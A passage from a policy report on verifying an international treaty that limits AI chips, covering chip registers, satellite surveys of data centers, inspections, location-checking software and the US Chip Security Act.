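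Serial numbers would make the balance much more useful. Inspectors could match each chip sold against the declarations, then ask the last known buyer of every missing chip what happened to it. Warranty returns would account for some of the missing chips. Drawing up a separate balance for each buyer also helps. A gap of 50,000 chips would go unnoticed in the world total, but it was conspicuous in the records of a single company, Megaspeed.

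### Broken chips

The draft treaty keeps a broken chip on the register until inspectors certify its destruction. This is sensible because many faulty chips work again after a reset or repair, and others contain reusable parts, such as memory. The draft treaty also bans salvage without permission.

Otherwise, a company could easily remove working chips from the count by falsely reporting that they had failed. If it had a million H100s and 1 percent failed each year, but it reported 4 percent, it could move 30,000 working chips a year to a hidden site and its accounts would still balance. The reported failure rate would look normal beside Titan's. Even at DeepSeek's slower training rate, 30,000 H100s could complete a run of more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

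Baker would have inspectors watch the destruction, with cameras running when they are away. Baker also suggests storing old chips until they are unusable or obsolete, as an alternative to destroying them. Storage works less well under a cap on production, because old chips stay valuable for longer and better training methods keep increasing what they can do. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to encourage owners to hand them over.

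### Satellite images and power data

Epoch AI's survey of data centers shows how much outsiders can find without the owners' help. *AI data centers* reports that Epoch AI's public directory covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites, in September 2026. By 3 December the estimate had risen to 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The researchers compare the computing power at the listed sites with a world total based on sales data, so errors in either figure affect the percentage.

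Epoch AI finds candidate sites through news reports, company statements and permits, then looks in satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. The number and size of the cooling fans indicate how much heat the building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. At a Google building in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

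The last step is to convert power into chips, usually by assuming that the site uses the chips its owner was buying a few months earlier. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. If it estimates that a site has 50,000 chips, the real number could easily be 36,000 or 70,000. Satellite images can reveal an undeclared building, but the chip estimates are too rough for inspectors to check a serial-number register against them.

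The survey also misses many data centers below 100 megawatts. At about 2 kilowatts per B200, including cooling, a 90-megawatt site could hold 45,000 B200s, or more than 110,000 H100e. Amazon's standard buildings are hard to survey because they have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Coverage outside the United States is thinner. Only three of the 86 sites are in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Intelligence agencies should do better, since they don't depend on published permits. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100e. Sites of that capacity will become harder to find as chips improve, because they will draw less power. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 15 megawatts, but one with the same capacity in B200s draws only about 8.

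Electricity records could help find disguised data centers. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminum smelter to make sure that nobody has converted it into one. However, power data won't reveal chips in storage, and a few dozen chips draw too little power to stand out.

### Inspections and informants

Inspectors visiting a large data center can recognize it immediately, but at declared sites they have the harder task of finding chips that the owner left off the list. Baker suggests that they count the chips in each server room, check the building against its floor plan for hidden rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody can move chips between rooms ahead of them.

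Finding undeclared sites is less certain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats inspections for them only as a supplement to other methods. A government might put a data center underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small sites.

The draft treaty allows at most 20 inspections of suspicious sites in each country per year, and each inspection would need the unanimous approval of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block a search of its own territory. If the council approved an inspection, the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The 130 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days fit in 17 servers, which one truck could remove in that time. The treaty lets officials search vehicles that leave during the wait, but the United States and China, as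 council members, would learn of a request before the 24 hours began.

With only 20 inspections a year, inspectors would need good information about where to look. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing data center builders, cooling technicians and equipment sellers, and offering whistleblowers protection and asylum. A leak is more likely when more people know about a project. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 and 529 to Llama 3, not including many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. A project that copied published methods on a few hundred chips would need far fewer people, and AI systems can now do some of the work.

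### Moving chips into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues want nearly all AI chips in declared facilities that inspectors can watch. They think this is currently the only workable option short of destroying the chips, because today's chips can't be trusted to report on themselves. Large data centers could stay where they are if their owners let inspectors install monitoring equipment. Groups of chips smaller than 1,000 H100e would have to move into shared facilities. The owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

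Moving the chips could take much longer than finding them. If 1 percent of the stock had to move, and those chips were all H100s, they would need about 600 megawatts of power and cooling. Epoch AI reports that the largest new data centers take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, far longer than the treaty's 120 days. Chips without a place to run could wait in sealed storage, but their owners couldn't use them there.

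Governments could reduce resistance by subsidizing electricity at the shared sites or buying the chips outright. Buying 1 percent of the stock would cost about $11 billion at the average price of $28,200 for an H100 or H200 in early 2025. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could also take chips by eminent domain, which requires it to pay the owners.

Moving chips makes later counts much easier, since inspectors have fewer places to visit. They can also verify that a chip is switched off. Moving chips does not by itself add any that earlier searches missed.

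### Location checks through software

A software update could let some existing chips report where they are. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back.

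The server also has to identify which chip is responding. Baker and colleagues explain that this requires a secret key inside the chip that the owner can't read or replace, and hardware that runs only approved system software. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced such security features, and Nvidia introduced its version with the H100. In December 2025 Nvidia told Reuters that it had built optional location software, which it would offer first for Blackwell chips while it looked at options for Hopper and Ampere, the generation that includes the A100. No update can add missing security hardware to an older chip, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

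Owners can also refuse the update. Scher and colleagues propose bundling it with security fixes, so owners who refuse it would have to run outdated software. This might work on companies and individuals, but a government with a hidden data center could disconnect it from the internet and never update it. Location software is therefore better at showing that declared chips have stayed in place than at finding undeclared ones.

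Better protection would take years to develop and install. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that secure monitoring features for chips would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions could be ready in months. The estimate assumes a capable government adversary that would face serious consequences if caught. Scher and colleagues think that retrofitting old chips could then take another one to two years, provided somebody was already tracking them. If both estimates are right and work began now, the retrofits would be finished between late 2029 and late 2033. By late 2033, many of today's chips would be near the end of their lives.

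Another option is to attach monitoring devices to the outside of existing equipment. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that measure power use and devices that read the data passing between chips. Monitoring every chip closely could require millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would give a less exact picture of what the chips were doing.

### The Chip Security Act

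In the United States, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, would require location checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for any covered chip that is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred" to or within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a location signal, or it could be periodic inspections or inventories.

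Under that wording, the act would cover some chips already sold. If a data center in Malaysia sold its old H100s to another company there, the transfer would appear to bring them under the rule. But the quoted clause would not require a check if the first company kept them. The clause also leaves out chips that stay in the United States, where about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone. The act could gradually add older chips to the records as they change hands abroad, but it would not produce a full inventory.

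The bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that the bill was one of three chip-security measures that might become part of the Senate's annual defense bill. Rehman expected the final text in December.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's optional software supports Foster's account, at least for the newest chips.

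Rehman, who has no legal training, criticizes the inspections because periodic visits need not be random or made at short notice, so a smuggler who knew the schedule could return the chips before the inspectors arrived.

### Objections on cost, secrecy and trust

Chip owners would probably complain first about the cost. Baker estimates that inspecting large AI data centers would cost about as much as the IAEA's inspections, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, less than 0.1% of what buyers spent on AI chips in 2025. Baker warns that the estimate is very rough, and it assumes at most about a thousand large data centers. Searching for every group of chips above 16 H100e would involve many universities and small companies, and moving their chips would cost extra.

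Companies may also fear that declarations would reveal their plans to competitors, and governments may fear giving an enemy a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the location and number of a company's chips are much less sensitive than its models or code, which a register of chips doesn't need to include. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Epoch AI already publishes much of this information for the largest data centers. The objection is stronger for military sites and for smaller companies that nobody has surveyed.

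Trust is harder to secure, because a government could help hide the chips it is supposed to find. Scher and colleagues propose letting the United States and China each run its own verification effort, using its intelligence agencies as well as the shared records. Nuclear inspectors have often relied on intelligence agencies. The IAEA learned of undeclared facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from them. But an agency that has found a hidden cluster may not want to reveal how it did so.

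Baker recommends starting with a limited system whose powers governments can expand later. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities. The IAEA gained much of its power to look for undeclared sites only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. A chip agreement could likewise start with sites above 10,000 H100e and sales records for everything else. Collecting the sales records is more urgent, because companies may discard them and the people who remember the sales will leave their jobs.
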